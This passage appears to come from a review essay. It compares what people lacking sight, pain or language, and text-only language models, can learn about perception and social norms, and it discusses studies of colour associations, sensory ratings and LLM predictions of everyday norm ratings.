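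All these studies assume that psychopaths lack the feeling in question, which is now in doubt. Palo Alto University's *When Does a Man Become a Monster?* summarises a 2025 review by Rasmus Rosenberg Larsen and colleagues of 66 studies that tested empathy or the recognition of emotions in people assessed with the Hare checklist. Of the 1,672 results reported, 89% showed no statistically significant link with psychopathy. The other 11% or so is roughly double what chance alone would produce, but Larsen and colleagues attribute much of that to researchers trying several analyses and reporting the ones that gave significant results. Counting results is a crude method, however, because a test can miss a real difference, and many of the tests rely on people describing their own empathy.

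Other evidence suggests some deficit. *Psychopathic traits and theory of mind task performance* (2023), a meta-analysis, found that people with more of the emotional and interpersonal traits did worse at working out what others think and feel. Still, if psychopaths differ only slightly from other people in both empathy and moral judgement, we can't learn much from psychopathy about what moral judgement would be like without empathy. People who cannot feel pain are a much better test because there is no doubt about what they lack.

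### Brain damage in early childhood

A few people have suffered damage to the prefrontal cortex, behind the forehead, before they could have learned much about right and wrong. Anderson, Bechara and colleagues (1999) described two of them in *Impairment of social and moral behavior related to early damage in human prefrontal cortex*. A car ran over one at 15 months, and surgeons removed a tumour from the other at three months. Both grew up in stable homes with well-adjusted siblings and scored normally on most intelligence tests. As adults, they lied, stole and showed little guilt. When asked about moral dilemmas, they reasoned like young children, mostly about how to avoid punishment.

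People who suffer similar damage as adults may also start to behave badly, but they can usually still state the rules. Anderson and colleagues therefore suggested that early damage prevents people from acquiring social and moral knowledge, whereas later damage mainly prevents them from using it. *Arrested development* (Taber-Thomas, Asp and colleagues, 2014) found a similar contrast in a somewhat larger group. Patients with early damage, but not those with adult damage, were more willing than others to approve of breaking a rule or hurting someone for their own benefit.

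If this is right, words were not enough for these patients, who must have heard the rules from their parents many times. But it's hard to say what they were missing. The damaged region helps people learn from reward and punishment, so the patients may have had trouble learning from any kind of consequence, including a parent's disappointment. Children who steal and lie are also treated differently by teachers and other children, so they lose some of the ordinary experience that others learn from. It's also unclear how common this outcome is, because there are only a few patients, their lesions differ in size, and doctors are more likely to notice and study patients who get into trouble.

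These patients are not a reliable model of psychopathy, because the evidence for a shared cause is poor. Deming, Griffiths and colleagues (2024), in *Psychopathy and medial frontal cortex*, reviewed brain-imaging studies and mostly found no relationship between psychopathy and the middle part of the frontal lobes.

### Growing up with people but little language

Most deaf children have hearing parents who can't sign when the child is born. Unless the child can understand speech with a hearing aid or implant, she may spend years with a loving family whose conversations she can't follow. She sees people hug, argue and take turns, so she has a good deal of social experience, but she understands little of what they say about these interactions.

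Researchers have mostly tested such children with the false-belief task. In a common version, a doll called Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves. Another doll, Anne, moves the marble to a box. The child then says where Sally will look when she comes back. To answer "in the basket", the child has to predict Sally's action from a belief of Sally's that the child knows is false. Most hearing children succeed by about the age of five. Understanding false beliefs matters for moral judgement because people blame someone who knowingly took a stranger's coat more than someone who mistook it for her own.

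In *Deafness, Conversation and Theory of Mind* (1995), the psychologists Candida Peterson and Michael Siegal reported that about two-thirds of 26 deaf Australian children, aged 8 to 13 and of normal intelligence, failed a false-belief task. They suspected that the children had missed out on conversations about what people think and want. An obvious alternative is that the children didn't understand the question.

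Schick, de Villiers and colleagues (2007) answered much of this objection in *Language and Theory of Mind*. They tested 176 deaf children aged roughly four to eight, partly with tasks that needed very little language. Deaf children of hearing parents were behind on these tasks too, whether they signed or spoke. Deaf children of deaf parents, who had seen sign language from birth, did as well as hearing children of the same age, so deafness itself doesn't cause the delay.

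The children's vocabulary and their understanding of sentences such as "Sally thinks the marble is in the basket" independently predicted success. That sentence can be true even if the marble is somewhere else, so it gives a child a way to keep track of a belief that doesn't match the facts. Grammar seems to have similarly helped Kelli, the blind girl, to understand "see".

Evidence from Nicaragua suggests that living among people for years does not make up for limited language in learning that others can hold false beliefs. Deaf people there had little contact with one another until special schools opened in the late 1970s. The pupils developed a sign language, which later pupils made richer. Jennie Pyers and Ann Senghas report in *Language Promotes False-Belief Understanding* (2009) that the first generation of signers, by then adults, used few signs for thinking and knowing. Most of them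 failed a false-belief task in which they had to complete a story told in pictures. Younger signers, who had learned the richer language, did better. Two years later, some of the older signers had started to use more signs for mental states, and their understanding of false beliefs had improved as well.

Those adults had decades of social experience, so participation alone had not been enough. The study included few signers. It also can't fully separate the effect of having words for beliefs from the effect of talking to more people, because a richer language brings more conversation and more friends. In *Visible Social Interactions Do Not Support the Development of False Belief Understanding in the Absence of Linguistic Input* (2017), Deanna Gagne and Marie Coppola found the same difficulty with false beliefs in deaf Nicaraguan adults who had never learned a shared sign language and communicated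 with gestures they had made up at home.

The effects of a late start may also last after a child becomes fluent. Richardson, Koster-Hale and colleagues (2020), in *Reduced neural selectivity for mental states in deaf children with delayed exposure to sign language*, scanned children as they watched stories in American Sign Language. In most people, a region towards the back of the right side of the brain responds particularly to stories about what somebody thinks. In 12 deaf children who were first exposed to sign language up to seven years late, that region was less selective for such stories than in children of the same age who had signed from birth.

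None of these studies tested norms. Someone who never thinks about false beliefs could still learn by watching that people queue for the bus or take off their shoes at the door. They would have more trouble with norms that depend on what others know, such as not mentioning a surprise party to the person it is for.

### Inferring a norm from one action

Three-year-olds who can hear need little evidence to conclude that a norm exists. In *The Sources of Normativity* (2008), Rakoczy, Warneken and Tomasello taught young children a made-up game called "daxing" and showed them one action that counted as daxing and one that was a mistake. A puppet then announced that it would dax and made the mistake. Three-year-olds objected, often by telling the puppet that the game didn't go like that. Two-year-olds objected less clearly.

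The children in that experiment had heard the game's name and seen an adult treat an action as a mistake. Schmidt, Rakoczy and Tomasello (2011) left out such language in *Young children attribute normativity to novel actions without pedagogy or normative language*. Three-year-olds still protested when a puppet did things differently, as long as the adult had treated the action as familiar. They saw no norm if the adult seemed to be making it up on the spot. Later work suggests that children aren't always this careful to tell a custom from a whim. In *Young Children See a Single Action and Infer a Social Norm* (2016), Schmidt, Butler and colleagues found that three-year-olds would enforce a "norm" after seeing an adult do something once, with no sign that anyone else did it or should.

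Most of this research took place in Germany, and children's readiness to correct a puppet might be a local habit. Kanngiesser, Schäfer and colleagues (2022) partly tested this in *Children across societies enforce conventional norms but in culturally variable ways* by teaching a sorting game to 376 children aged five to eight in eight societies. In every society, children intervened more often when another child seemed to break the rules than when the other child followed them, but how often and how they intervened varied considerably. Because the experimenters had taught the rules, the study is stronger evidence that children everywhere enforce norms than that they infer them from a single action.

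These experiments show how a child can pick up arbitrary rules that nobody has put into words, which should be the hardest kind to learn from language alone. The children all had a language and several years of family life, so the experiments don't show that participation would work without language. A child who watches how her family sits down to dinner may need to see it only once to learn the rules, but she will sometimes mistake an uncle's odd habit for one. Usually somebody laughs or tells her that only Uncle does that, much as other players' reactions correct the boy who learns chess by watching. Someone who only read about the dinner could make the same mistake, but nobody at the table would notice and correct it.

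## How do language models compare with people born blind?

People born blind know some things only through words, so researchers often cite them as a reason to expect a lot from systems trained on text. A text-only model learns about everything this way. It has never seen a lion or climbed a stair, and nobody in its training text can notice its mistakes. The comparison is reasonable for colour, which neither can perceive, but much weaker for manners, which blind people learn by living among other people.

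Early work mostly examined how much perceptual information text contains. Speed and colleagues note that word co-occurrence can predict which sense a word is connected with, though only coarsely, and Lewis and colleagues' word vectors partly matched how people sort animals by appearance. *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?* (2021) found that systems trained only on text arrange colour words somewhat as human vision arranges colours. Language models matched human perception more closely than simple co-occurrence counts did, and the match was better for warm colours than for cool ones. *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities* extended the finding beyond colour. It also reported that GPT-4 sorted the same colours into different categories when asked in Russian than when asked in English.

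### How blue comes to be cold

Most English speakers associate red with heat and blue with cold, and so do many people born blind. In *Learning about color from language*, Liu, van Paridon and Lupyan (2025) trained word vectors on various collections of spoken and written English and used them to predict how blind and sighted people associate colours with adjectives. Vectors trained on fiction made the best predictions, better than GPT-4's.

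Two earlier conference papers from the same group describe the method in detail. The first, by van Paridon, Liu and Lupyan (2021), in *How do blind people know that blue is cold?*, used ratings that Saysani and colleagues had collected from 12 people born blind and 20 sighted people. Each person had placed nine colours on 17 seven-point scales, such as cold to hot, unripe to ripe, and selfless to jealous. To place "blue" on the temperature scale, the researchers subtracted the vector for "cold" from the vector for "hot", which gives a direction running from cold to hot, and measured how far "blue" points along it:

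cos(**hot** − **cold**, **blue**)

A positive number means blue is towards the hot end, and a negative number means it is towards the cold end. The program's only information about temperature and colour comes from the text.

For each standard deviation further along such a direction a colour lay, sighted people's ratings were 0.68 standard deviations higher on average, and blind people's were 0.46 higher. Some word pairs are almost automatic (18% of people who hear "unripe" answer "green"), but when the researchers allowed for these, the effects were still 0.58 for sighted people and 0.37 for blind people.

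The vectors predicted blind people's ratings less well than sighted people's, although one might expect the opposite if blind people relied entirely on word statistics. This is partly because blind participants agreed less with each other, which limits how well anything can predict their ratings. The gap also narrowed, to 0.40 for sighted participants and 0.33 for blind participants, when van Paridon and Lupyan added 130 sighted students in *Implicit Communication of Word Meaning Through Co-occurrence*. The vectors therefore show that the associations can be learned from text, but they are weaker evidence about how any blind person learned them.

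The researchers also deleted parts of the fiction and trained the vectors again. They first removed sentences that contain both a colour and an adjective from the scales, such as one about lips that are blue with cold. These made up about 1% of the text, and removing them made almost no difference to the predictions. They then removed every sentence containing one of the words closest in meaning to the colours and adjectives, which was 80% of the text, and the predictions got worse. Finally, they asked 100 students to name things that fit a colour and an adjective together, such as something red and fast, and removed every sentence containing an answer that at least two students had given. There were only 242 such words, and the sentences containing them made up 31% of the text, but removing them worsened the predictions the most. The amount of text removed can't be the main reason, because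 removing 80% had a smaller effect.

The vectors therefore seem to connect "blue" with "cold" mostly through a third word, such as "ice", that occurs near both. Van Paridon and Lupyan checked this by recording how much each sentence moved "blue" towards "cold" during training. The thousand sentences that moved it most each contained "blue", "cold" or "hot", but only a few contained more than one of these words. One of the thousand described cold seaside air that smelled of fish and pine, and didn't mention "blue".

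This is a small but clear case of a learner acquiring an association that its texts seldom state, even after every sentence that might have stated it was removed. A model might similarly connect lifts with quiet voices through sentences about strangers, without ever meeting the rule. However, colour associations may be unusually easy to learn from text. Van Paridon and colleagues suggest that fiction works well because it is full of idioms, such as turning green with jealousy, and that these idioms may be the main source of some associations. If so, those associations come from language itself. The greyness of hippos and the distance at which people stand from each other in a queue are different, because they are facts about the world that a text can only report to a learner who hasn't observed them.

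It also isn't clear that fiction has the same role for people. Among 100 students, the ratings of those who read more fiction did not match the fiction-trained vectors more closely. The researchers suggest that students at one university have already absorbed much the same books and television, so a little more reading makes no difference.

### Better on feelings than on movement

Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, looked far beyond colour, which is only a small part of what people know about the world through their bodies. They used ratings that thousands of people had given to about 4,400 English words for earlier studies. Seven of the 18 rating scales, such as how pleasant, exciting or concrete something is, had no direct connection with a particular sense or movement. Six measured how much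 people experience it through sight, hearing, touch, taste, smell and sensations inside the body, and five measured how much they experience it by moving the feet and legs, hands and arms, mouth, torso or head.

The researchers gave the same instructions to GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM, which had trained on text, and to GPT-4 and Google's Gemini, which had also trained on images. The only change was to ask how much "human beings", rather than "you", experience a word through the senses, because the models had replied to the original question that they had no body. That makes the task more like the one Speed and colleagues gave blind people, who also rated what people in general experience.

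Xu and colleagues measured how closely one person's ratings resembled another's to set a standard for a good match. The table shows the number of scales on which each model's ratings resembled individual people's at least about that closely.

| Model | General scales (of 7) | Senses (of 6) | Movement (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 (text) | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| PaLM (text) | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4 (text and images) | 7 | 4 | 2 |
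| Gemini (text and images) | 3 | 0 | 0 |

GPT-3.5's pleasantness ratings had a correlation of 0.90 with people's average ratings. Xu and colleagues suggest that the results on movement were poor either because people seldom describe how they move, which would be another case of reporting bias, or because knowledge of movement depends more on having a body.

In Speed and colleagues' study, blind and sighted people agreed almost perfectly about touch and smell but much less about sight. GPT-3.5, tested in a separate study, fell short on every sense. The two studies used different words and languages, so their numbers aren't comparable. The contrast is still what one would expect, because blind people can learn through their other senses and a text-only model has no senses to learn through.

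Xu and colleagues also examined whether training on images explains why GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5. The improvement was largest on scales closely connected with sight, such as how easy a thing is to picture. The correlation for concreteness, for instance, rose from 0.71 to 0.93, while the one for excitement stayed at 0.64. A scale's connection with sight accounted for about 70% of the variation in improvement between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and for about 26% between PaLM and Gemini.

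This fits the idea that images helped, but some of the paper's other results don't. On taste, which images can hardly teach, GPT-3.5 fell far short of matching individual people, while GPT-4 nearly matched them. So something besides images must have improved between the two. DeepSeek-V3, a later model trained on text, performed comparably to GPT-4. Together, these results suggest that images are one way to improve a model's ratings and that more or better training on text may be another. The four main models are now old, so their failures are poor evidence of what today's models would get wrong.

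### Very pink parties

Extending an idea to a new case is harder than rating a familiar word. Ethan Nadler, Douglas Guilbeault and colleagues tested this harder task with colour metaphors in *Statistical or Embodied?* (2025), comparing people with normal colour vision, colour-blind people, painters and GPT. According to Stanford's *Does AI interpret colors like we do?* (2025), they tested more than 500 men with normal colour vision and more than 150 colour-blind men, and put each question to GPT-3.5 over 100 times. Participants chose which of a dozen colours best or least matched a word. Some words have an obvious colour ("grass"), but most don't, such as "sociology", "three" and the invented word "smeex".

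For any given word, between 20% and 40% of people picked the same colour, where random choices would give 8%. GPT-3.5 was consistent as well, although asking one model a hundred times is more like questioning one person repeatedly than polling a hundred people. Its choices often differed from people's. It matched "math" with blue, as people did, but matched the invented word "gricker" with green, where people favoured grey. The differences were larger for opposites. People most often chose pink as the opposite of "math", and GPT-3.5 chose purple. Guilbeault calls many of its answers nonsensical, which seems harsh, since mathematics has no true opposite colour. But people still agree on an answer, and the model's failure to find it needs explaining.

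*Can ChatGPT actually “see” red?* (McNulty, 2025) reports that, in the part of the study about whole sentences, ChatGPT sensibly explained "it was a very pink party" by connecting pink with happiness and love, but had more trouble with "the meeting made him burgundy". Painters were the best at interpreting new metaphors, and the Cognitive Science Society's *Color Metaphors, Language Models, and Embodied Minds* adds that their interpretations were the richest in perceptual detail. This may be because they work with pigments. But painters presumably also read and talk about colour more than most people, so their advantage could come from experience, language or both.

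The colour-blind participants answered much like those with normal vision, and both groups' answers differed more from GPT-3.5's. In the AIhub interview *Statistical or embodied?* (2026), Guilbeault argues that if colour-blind people relied only on word statistics, their answers should have resembled the model's. He thinks they also draw on emotions, sounds and whatever colour or brightness they can see. Most people, for example, feel that "bouba" is a round word and "kiki" a spiky one, and that kind of feeling might help with "gricker".

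This argument shows that colour-blind people don't reason like GPT-3.5, but it is weaker evidence about what can be learned from language than it seems. Most colour-blind people see several colours, so studying them doesn't test what someone could learn about colour from words alone. They have also heard different language from what the model trained on, and far less of it, and may have learned different things from it in different ways. Studying people born blind is a better test. *The Understanding of Visual Metaphors by the Congenitally Blind* found no difference between them and sighted people in understanding conventional visual metaphors. But people can learn such metaphors as whole phrases, as they can with the touch idioms.

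Mukherjee, Mohapatra and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Estimate Fine‐Grained Human Color–Concept Associations*, used a finer measure and reached a more favourable conclusion about models. They used ratings from about 700 American students of how strongly 70 concepts, from "banana" to "justice", go with each of 71 colours. They asked GPT-4 for the same ratings, identifying the colours by the six-character codes that web pages use, such as #FFFFFF for white. For the average concept, GPT-4's ratings correlated with the students' at 0.71, while those of two random halves of the students correlated at 0.93. GPT-4's correlation with the students ranged from 0.08 to 0.93 across concepts.

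GPT-4 matched the students' colour associations least well on the concepts they disagreed about most. It came much closer to people on concepts like "love", which people associate strongly with a few colours, than on concepts like "leisure", which they don't. Once the researchers took this into account, it made no difference whether a concept was abstract. That is encouraging because social knowledge involves many abstract concepts. It suggests that a model learns an association well when people share it, whether or not they can see the thing itself.

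A version of GPT-4 that accepts images scored 0.76 when it received a coloured square instead of a code, which was not reliably different from the best result with codes. It did somewhat better with both (0.80). A method that takes colours from Google's image search results scored 0.57, so pictures alone recover less of what people associate with colours than language and pictures do together.

Colour codes in web pages complicate the comparison with blind people. The codes appear next to ordinary words, so a system trained on web pages receives something like a precise record of colour without seeing any. For example, a designer's page about a beach holiday may contain the word "sand" and the exact code for the shade behind it. Mukherjee and colleagues call this a text analogue of vision, and blind children do not overhear anything like it.

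### What a blind person has and a model lacks

Kelli, the blind girl in Landau and Gleitman's study, learned "look" and "see" while she handled objects and her mother talked to her. Blind adults' knowledge builds on this kind of experience, even when it seems to come purely from words. They know what a surface is from touch, what distance is from walking, and what wanting to hide something is from dealing with other people. When they learn that a stare is a long, intense look, they already understand most of the ideas in that definition, whereas a text-only model has to learn those ideas from text too.

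Blind people can also steer their own learning by asking questions, and other people correct them. People correct social mistakes even more than factual ones, through raised voices, silences and explanations from friends afterwards. A text-only model can't choose which sentence it is trained on next. Its only correction during training is the penalty on its predictions, which is the same whether the wrong word was a falsehood or an unexpected synonym.

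Models, however, learn from far more language than children do. Children differ greatly in how much speech they hear, but at 5,000 to 30,000 words a day, a child would have heard roughly 20 to 110 million words by the age of ten. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, trained on about 300 billion tokens, or over 200 billion words. Xu and colleagues cite an estimate that a person would need 20,000 years to read that much. DeepSeek-V3 trained on about 15 trillion tokens, and the Qwen-3 models, which Mukherjee and colleagues also tested, trained on about 36 trillion, including computer code and text in many languages. The Qwen-3 total is over 200,000 times as much as a child at the top of that range would have heard by the age of ten.

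When a model and a blind adult give equally good answers, they may not have learned equally well. The blind adult will probably never encounter a fact that comes up once in a billion words, but the model's training text may contain it thousands of times. This difference matters most for facts that people almost never mention (reporting bias). Such facts still turn up occasionally in trillions of words, and a large enough model can learn from those few mentions what a person could learn only from direct experience.

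Sighted people wrote most of this text, much of it for readers who were not present, so they described things that nobody would bother to describe in conversation. Blind people also learn from sighted people's words, but mostly through speech. This difference between writing and speech may partly explain why fiction predicted colour associations so much better than the spoken English that van Paridon and colleagues tried. However, that spoken English came largely from news programmes and talk radio, not family conversations.

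The fiction Liu and colleagues used is closer in size to the language a person hears. It comes from the Corpus of Contemporary American English, which holds about a billion words in total, so the fiction section is at most a few times what a child in a talkative household hears by age ten. Results from this fiction are therefore better evidence than GPT-4's answers of what a person could learn from language.

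### Images and human feedback

Tests of what models learn from "language alone" often use models that may also have learned from images. Xu and colleagues concluded from the available information that GPT-4 had trained on both text and images, and treated it as a model with visual experience. Mukherjee and colleagues treated GPT-4 as the language-only model and compared it with the version that accepts images. Hauptman and colleagues also used a text-only GPT-4. A model that accepts only text may still have trained on images, and OpenAI has not published enough about GPT-4's training to establish whether this one did.

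Human feedback is a less obvious problem. After a model has learned to predict text, its developers usually pay people to write good answers and to choose the better of two answers that the model has produced. Further training makes the preferred kind of answer more likely. In the usual method, it raises the average of

*r* − β log(*p*new / *p*old)

where *r* is a score that estimates how much people would like an answer, and *p*new and *p*old are the probabilities of that answer under the model being adjusted and under the original. The second term is a penalty for moving away from the original model, and β sets how heavy it is. Nearly all the people who give this feedback can see, and all of them have bodies and have lived among others.

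Xu and colleagues argue that training on feedback doesn't affect their main findings, because the penalty keeps the adjusted model close to the one that learned from text. They are probably right about ratings such as how much people experience a harp through hearing, which feedback rarely concerns. But the penalty limits the average change over all answers, so a model could still change a great deal on the few subjects that most feedback is about, which include politeness, offence and harm. Feedback is therefore a serious problem for studies of social norms, though a minor one for studies of perception. It also makes the model a little more like a blind person, whom other people have corrected all her life, but the model then no longer shows what can be learned from language without correction.

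Mukherjee and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of images by comparing two small Qwen-3 models of the same size and design, one of which had also been trained on images. The correlation with people's colour ratings averaged 0.50 for that model and just under 0.4 for the text-only one. This comparison is much fairer than one between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but the model trained on images was also shown the coloured squares during the test. It may have done better because of what it had learned from images in training or because it was given the colours during the test.

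A clean test would compare two models trained on the same text, one of them also trained on images, by asking both the same questions in words. Neither model should be trained on human feedback. The text should be no more than a person could hear or read, and it should exclude colour codes and the published ratings against which the researchers plan to judge the answers. Some questions should concern invented things, as in the experiment with the spiky green gem, so that the answers could not have appeared in the training data. People born blind should answer the same questions, since most studies compare models only with sighted people. The researchers should also be able to delete sentences and retrain the models, which is how Liu and colleagues could tell what their vectors had learned from.

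Of the studies here, only the work with word vectors comes near this, because the vectors were trained without images or feedback, on text that the researchers controlled. Word vectors are also by far the weakest learners in these studies. Their successes are therefore good evidence that language carries the information, but we can infer little from their failures about what a better learner could get from the same text.

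### The octopus and the bear

Some critics think no such experiment could show that a model understands what it has learned. The computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020) that a system trained only on text cannot learn meaning. They define meaning as the relation between expressions and what speakers intend to communicate by them. These intentions concern things outside language, such as getting somebody to open a window. Text contains only the expressions, and they argue that no learner can work out the relation from those alone.

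They illustrate this with two English speakers stranded on separate islands, who send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it becomes so good at predicting the replies that it cuts the cable and takes one speaker's place. It manages small talk, and when the remaining speaker describes a catapult she has invented for coconuts, it can reply convincingly by praising the idea. But when a bear attacks her and she asks how to defend herself with some sticks, the octopus has no useful reply, because it has never come across bears or sticks.

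The octopus story turned out to be a poor prediction of what text-trained systems would be able to do. Current models give sensible advice about bears because people have written a great deal about them, while the octopus had only two people's chat to learn from. But Bender and Koller's main claim was that a good reply would not amount to understanding. Good replies can't refute that claim, because it is about what understanding is.

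The usual answer is that text reflects its writers' experience of the world. Van Paridon and Lupyan point out that most people who produce language have seen colours, and that this experience affects which words they use together. *Leveraging Context for Perceptual Prediction Using Word Embeddings* takes a similar view, citing an argument that language statistics implicitly contain knowledge from direct experience. On this account, "blue" and "ice" occur together partly because ice often looks blue, so a learner who picks up the pattern also learns something about ice.

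Philosophers also ask whether a language model's words refer to anything. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen argue in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (2024) that a word can get its reference from its history in a community of speakers. Many people who can't tell an elm from a beech still mean elms when they say "elm", because they use the word as other speakers do and some of those speakers can tell the difference. If a model's words belong to the same history, they might refer to elms too. The part of the argument most open to dispute is whether a model can take part in a word's history the way a person who defers to botanists does.

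Even if this reply succeeds, it shows less about the model than it may appear to. A blind woman who says "yellow" surely means yellow, but as the question about bananas showed, a person can mean a colour without knowing which things have it. The first reply, about traces of experience, is more useful here because it concerns what a learner can find out and because researchers can test it. The work on blue and cold is one such test, and its results support the reply for at least one kind of knowledge.

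Studies of people born blind don't settle the dispute. Their findings are compatible with Bender and Koller's argument, because a blind person connects most of her words with the world through touch, hearing and action, and then uses those words to learn the rest. Locke also allowed for this kind of learning. The octopus in Bender and Koller's thought experiment has no such words to start from. The studies do rule out a cruder argument that people often make about models, that nobody can understand a thing they have not experienced. Evidence reviewed in the same work on perceptual prediction suggests that sighted people's brains also store colour knowledge derived from language, alongside their visual knowledge of colour.

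### From colour to conduct

People born blind can learn a good deal through language about things they have never perceived. This removes one reason to think a language model must fail to learn social norms, but it gives little reason to expect success, because blind people have social experience that a model lacks. A person in the model's position would have to learn language without ever having lived among other people, which is impossible.

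The cases of people born without sight, pain or touch cannot be combined to predict how a language model would do, because each of these people could use the experience they still had to make up for what was missing. A learner that lacks all such experience might do far worse than any of them, or might do well in some way that none of them needed.

Xu and colleagues' results are a better guide to what a text-only model should do well. The text-only model in their study came closest to people in judging how pleasant or exciting things are, and norms have more to do with those qualities than with smell or leg movements. People often write about what they enjoyed, resented or found embarrassing, but seldom about where they put their feet. A text-only model should therefore be better at judging how rude it is to shout in a lift than at describing how people rearrange themselves when a fifth person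 gets in.

Every task in this section also tested knowledge by asking for it directly. A model that rates pleasantness very well could still fail to use what it knows about manners when nobody asks about them, just as Connolly's blind participants knew the colours of fruit but did not use that knowledge unless asked.

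## How accurately do language models predict everyday social norms?

Current language models can predict fairly precisely how Americans, on average, rate everyday behaviour such as laughing at a job interview. Only a few years ago, researchers assumed they would have to teach models these norms explicitly.

### Textbooks of manners

*Social Chemistry 101* (Forbes, Hwang and colleagues, 2020) collected about 292,000 rules of thumb, such as "It is rude to run a blender at 5am". Crowd workers wrote one to five rules for each of 104,000 one-sentence situations, as if explaining acceptable conduct to a five-year-old. The situations came from an advice column, a set of short stories and two Reddit forums where people confess to things or ask whether they were in the wrong. For "Punching a friend who stole from me", workers wrote that it is unacceptable to injure a person and that it is OK to want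 revenge. Language models trained on the collection learned to write plausible rules for new situations.

Much of this was what Collins calls relational tacit knowledge, which people could put into words but hadn't. The rule about blenders is an example, since few people had ever needed to state it.

In *Can machines learn morality?*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021) combined these rules with other collections to make the Commonsense Norm Bank, a set of 1.7 million judgements, and used it to train a system called Delphi. Delphi labelled killing a bear as wrong, killing a bear to save a child as okay, and killing a bear to please a child as wrong. On new examples from the bank, it gave the correct judgement 92.8% of the time. GPT-3, which was trained on web text but not on the bank, was correct 60.2% of the time. Jiang and colleagues took the gap as evidence that AI systems need "moral textbooks".

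The gap between Delphi's and GPT-3's scores is weaker evidence than it looks. Delphi was trained on over a million judgements from the same sources as the test, so it had learned the kind of answer that would be scored as correct. GPT-3 may have done badly because it lacked the knowledge or because the questions didn't elicit it, and a single score can't distinguish the two.

### Predicting 555 ratings

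Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025), in *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, tested general-purpose models without training them specifically on social norms. They combined 37 behaviours (such as belching, flirting and working on a laptop) with 15 situations (such as in church, on a date and in a lift) to produce 555 scenarios. Many were slightly odd, such as doing a jigsaw puzzle at a job interview. In January 2023, 555 people in the United States each rated 50 of the scenarios from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate).

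The researchers then asked each model to imagine that people from the United States had rated a scenario on this scale, and to estimate their average rating to two decimal places. They explained in the prompt that "writing on a bus" means writing while riding the bus, not on its surface. They asked each model every question five times and averaged its answers.

The researchers measured success in two ways. The first was the share of the variation in people's average ratings that a model's estimates accounted for (the squared correlation), which was 0.89 for GPT-4.5, 0.91 for GPT-5 and 0.82 for Claude Sonnet 4. The second was the average distance between a model's estimates and people's average ratings. The researchers calculated the same distance for each participant's own ratings and counted how many participants were further from the average than the model.

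| Model | Average error, in points | Participants with a larger error | The same, with the model's estimates rounded to whole numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 0.68 | 100% | 99.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.76 | 99.5% | 98.7% |
| GPT-5 | 0.81 | 99.1% | 97.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.87 | 98.0% | 96.0% |

GPT-5 had the highest correlation but a larger average error than GPT-4.5. This can happen because correlation doesn't measure how close a model's ratings are to people's. If people's averages for four scenarios are 3, 4, 5 and 6 and a model answers 1, 3, 5 and 7, the correlation is perfect, but the model is off by one point on average. Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026) reports that Matthew Grizzard and his colleagues compared the predictions of two older OpenAI models with the ratings of 940 people. The predictions correlated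 highly with the ratings but differed clearly from them in 52 of 60 situations.

An average error of 0.68 on a ten-point scale is small. Even a perfect predictor of what Americans think would have missed by about a quarter of a point, because the averages came from a sample and had a typical standard error of 0.32 points.

It's hard to judge how impressive it is to account for 89% of the variation, because many of the ratings are predictable from two simple facts: how acceptable each behaviour is in general, and how permissive each situation is. Fighting is inappropriate almost everywhere, and nearly anything is acceptable in one's own room. Someone who knew only these two facts could predict many ratings by adding them together. Knowing the exceptions takes norm competence. For example, praying aloud is fine in church, where most noise isn't. Strimling and colleagues don't report how well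 simple addition would have done, so we can't tell how much of the models' success came from predicting the exceptions.

The models' training data may also have included similar ratings, since the study extends one that Price and Bouffard published in 1974, which used the same scale. But the models made some large errors on scenarios as ordinary as reading in class, so they probably weren't just repeating old results.

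### Ana, who knows what everyone thinks

GPT-4.5 beat every participant, but this doesn't show that it knew the norms better than every participant. GPT-4.5 had to predict the average rating, while the participants rated how appropriate they themselves found the behaviour. A person who knows exactly what others think but doesn't always agree with them does badly on this measure.

Suppose Ana knows the average rating of every scenario. She is stricter than most people about food and phones, and more relaxed about singing and flirting. The numbers in this example are invented.

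| Scenario | Average rating | Ana's own rating | Ana's error | Model's estimate | Model's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eat on a bus | 4.0 | 2 | 2.0 | 4.8 | 0.8 |
| Sing in the park | 6.5 | 8 | 1.5 | 6.0 | 0.5 |
| Flirt in a lift | 3.0 | 4 | 1.0 | 2.2 | 0.8 |
| Talk on the phone in a restroom | 4.5 | 3 | 1.5 | 5.2 | 0.7 |
| Average error | | | 1.5 | | 0.7 |

Ana's error is more than twice the model's. If the researchers had asked her to predict the averages, her error would have been zero.

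More generally, a participant's error on a scenario is

|*k* + *d*|

where *k* is her mistake about what people think on average, and *d* is how far her own rating departs from what she believes they think. The model was asked only for a prediction, so its error is just |*k*|. For Ana, *k* is always zero and her whole error comes from *d*. The study can't separate the two for its real participants.

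Scoring answers by how close they are to the average human rating is most misleading when people disagree. If half the participants rate taking a selfie in church at 1 and the other half at 7, the average is 4, and every participant's rating is three points away from it. A model that answers 4 gets a perfect score, even though no participant gave that rating.

Strimling and colleagues acknowledge that the tasks differ, but defend the comparison by arguing that people who rate how appropriate something is are mostly reporting what they take the shared standard to be, not their own taste. If so, *d* is close to zero. The argument has some merit, since a woman who happily eats burgers on the bus may still call it inappropriate because she knows that other passengers mind the smell. But the researchers also cite work on pluralistic ignorance, in which people privately hold one view and wrongly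 believe that most others hold a different one. In those cases a person's own judgement differs from her estimate of everyone else's, so this work seems to me to count against the defence.

In a fair comparison, researchers would ask a new group of people the same question as the model, which is to predict the average rating. They would let people use decimals and perhaps pay them for accuracy. They would also compare each person's estimates with single replies from the model rather than an average of five, because averaging removes some of the random error. Models would probably still beat most people, who have their own mistaken ideas about what others think. But people like Ana would do much better than they did in 2025, and I doubt any model would beat everybody.

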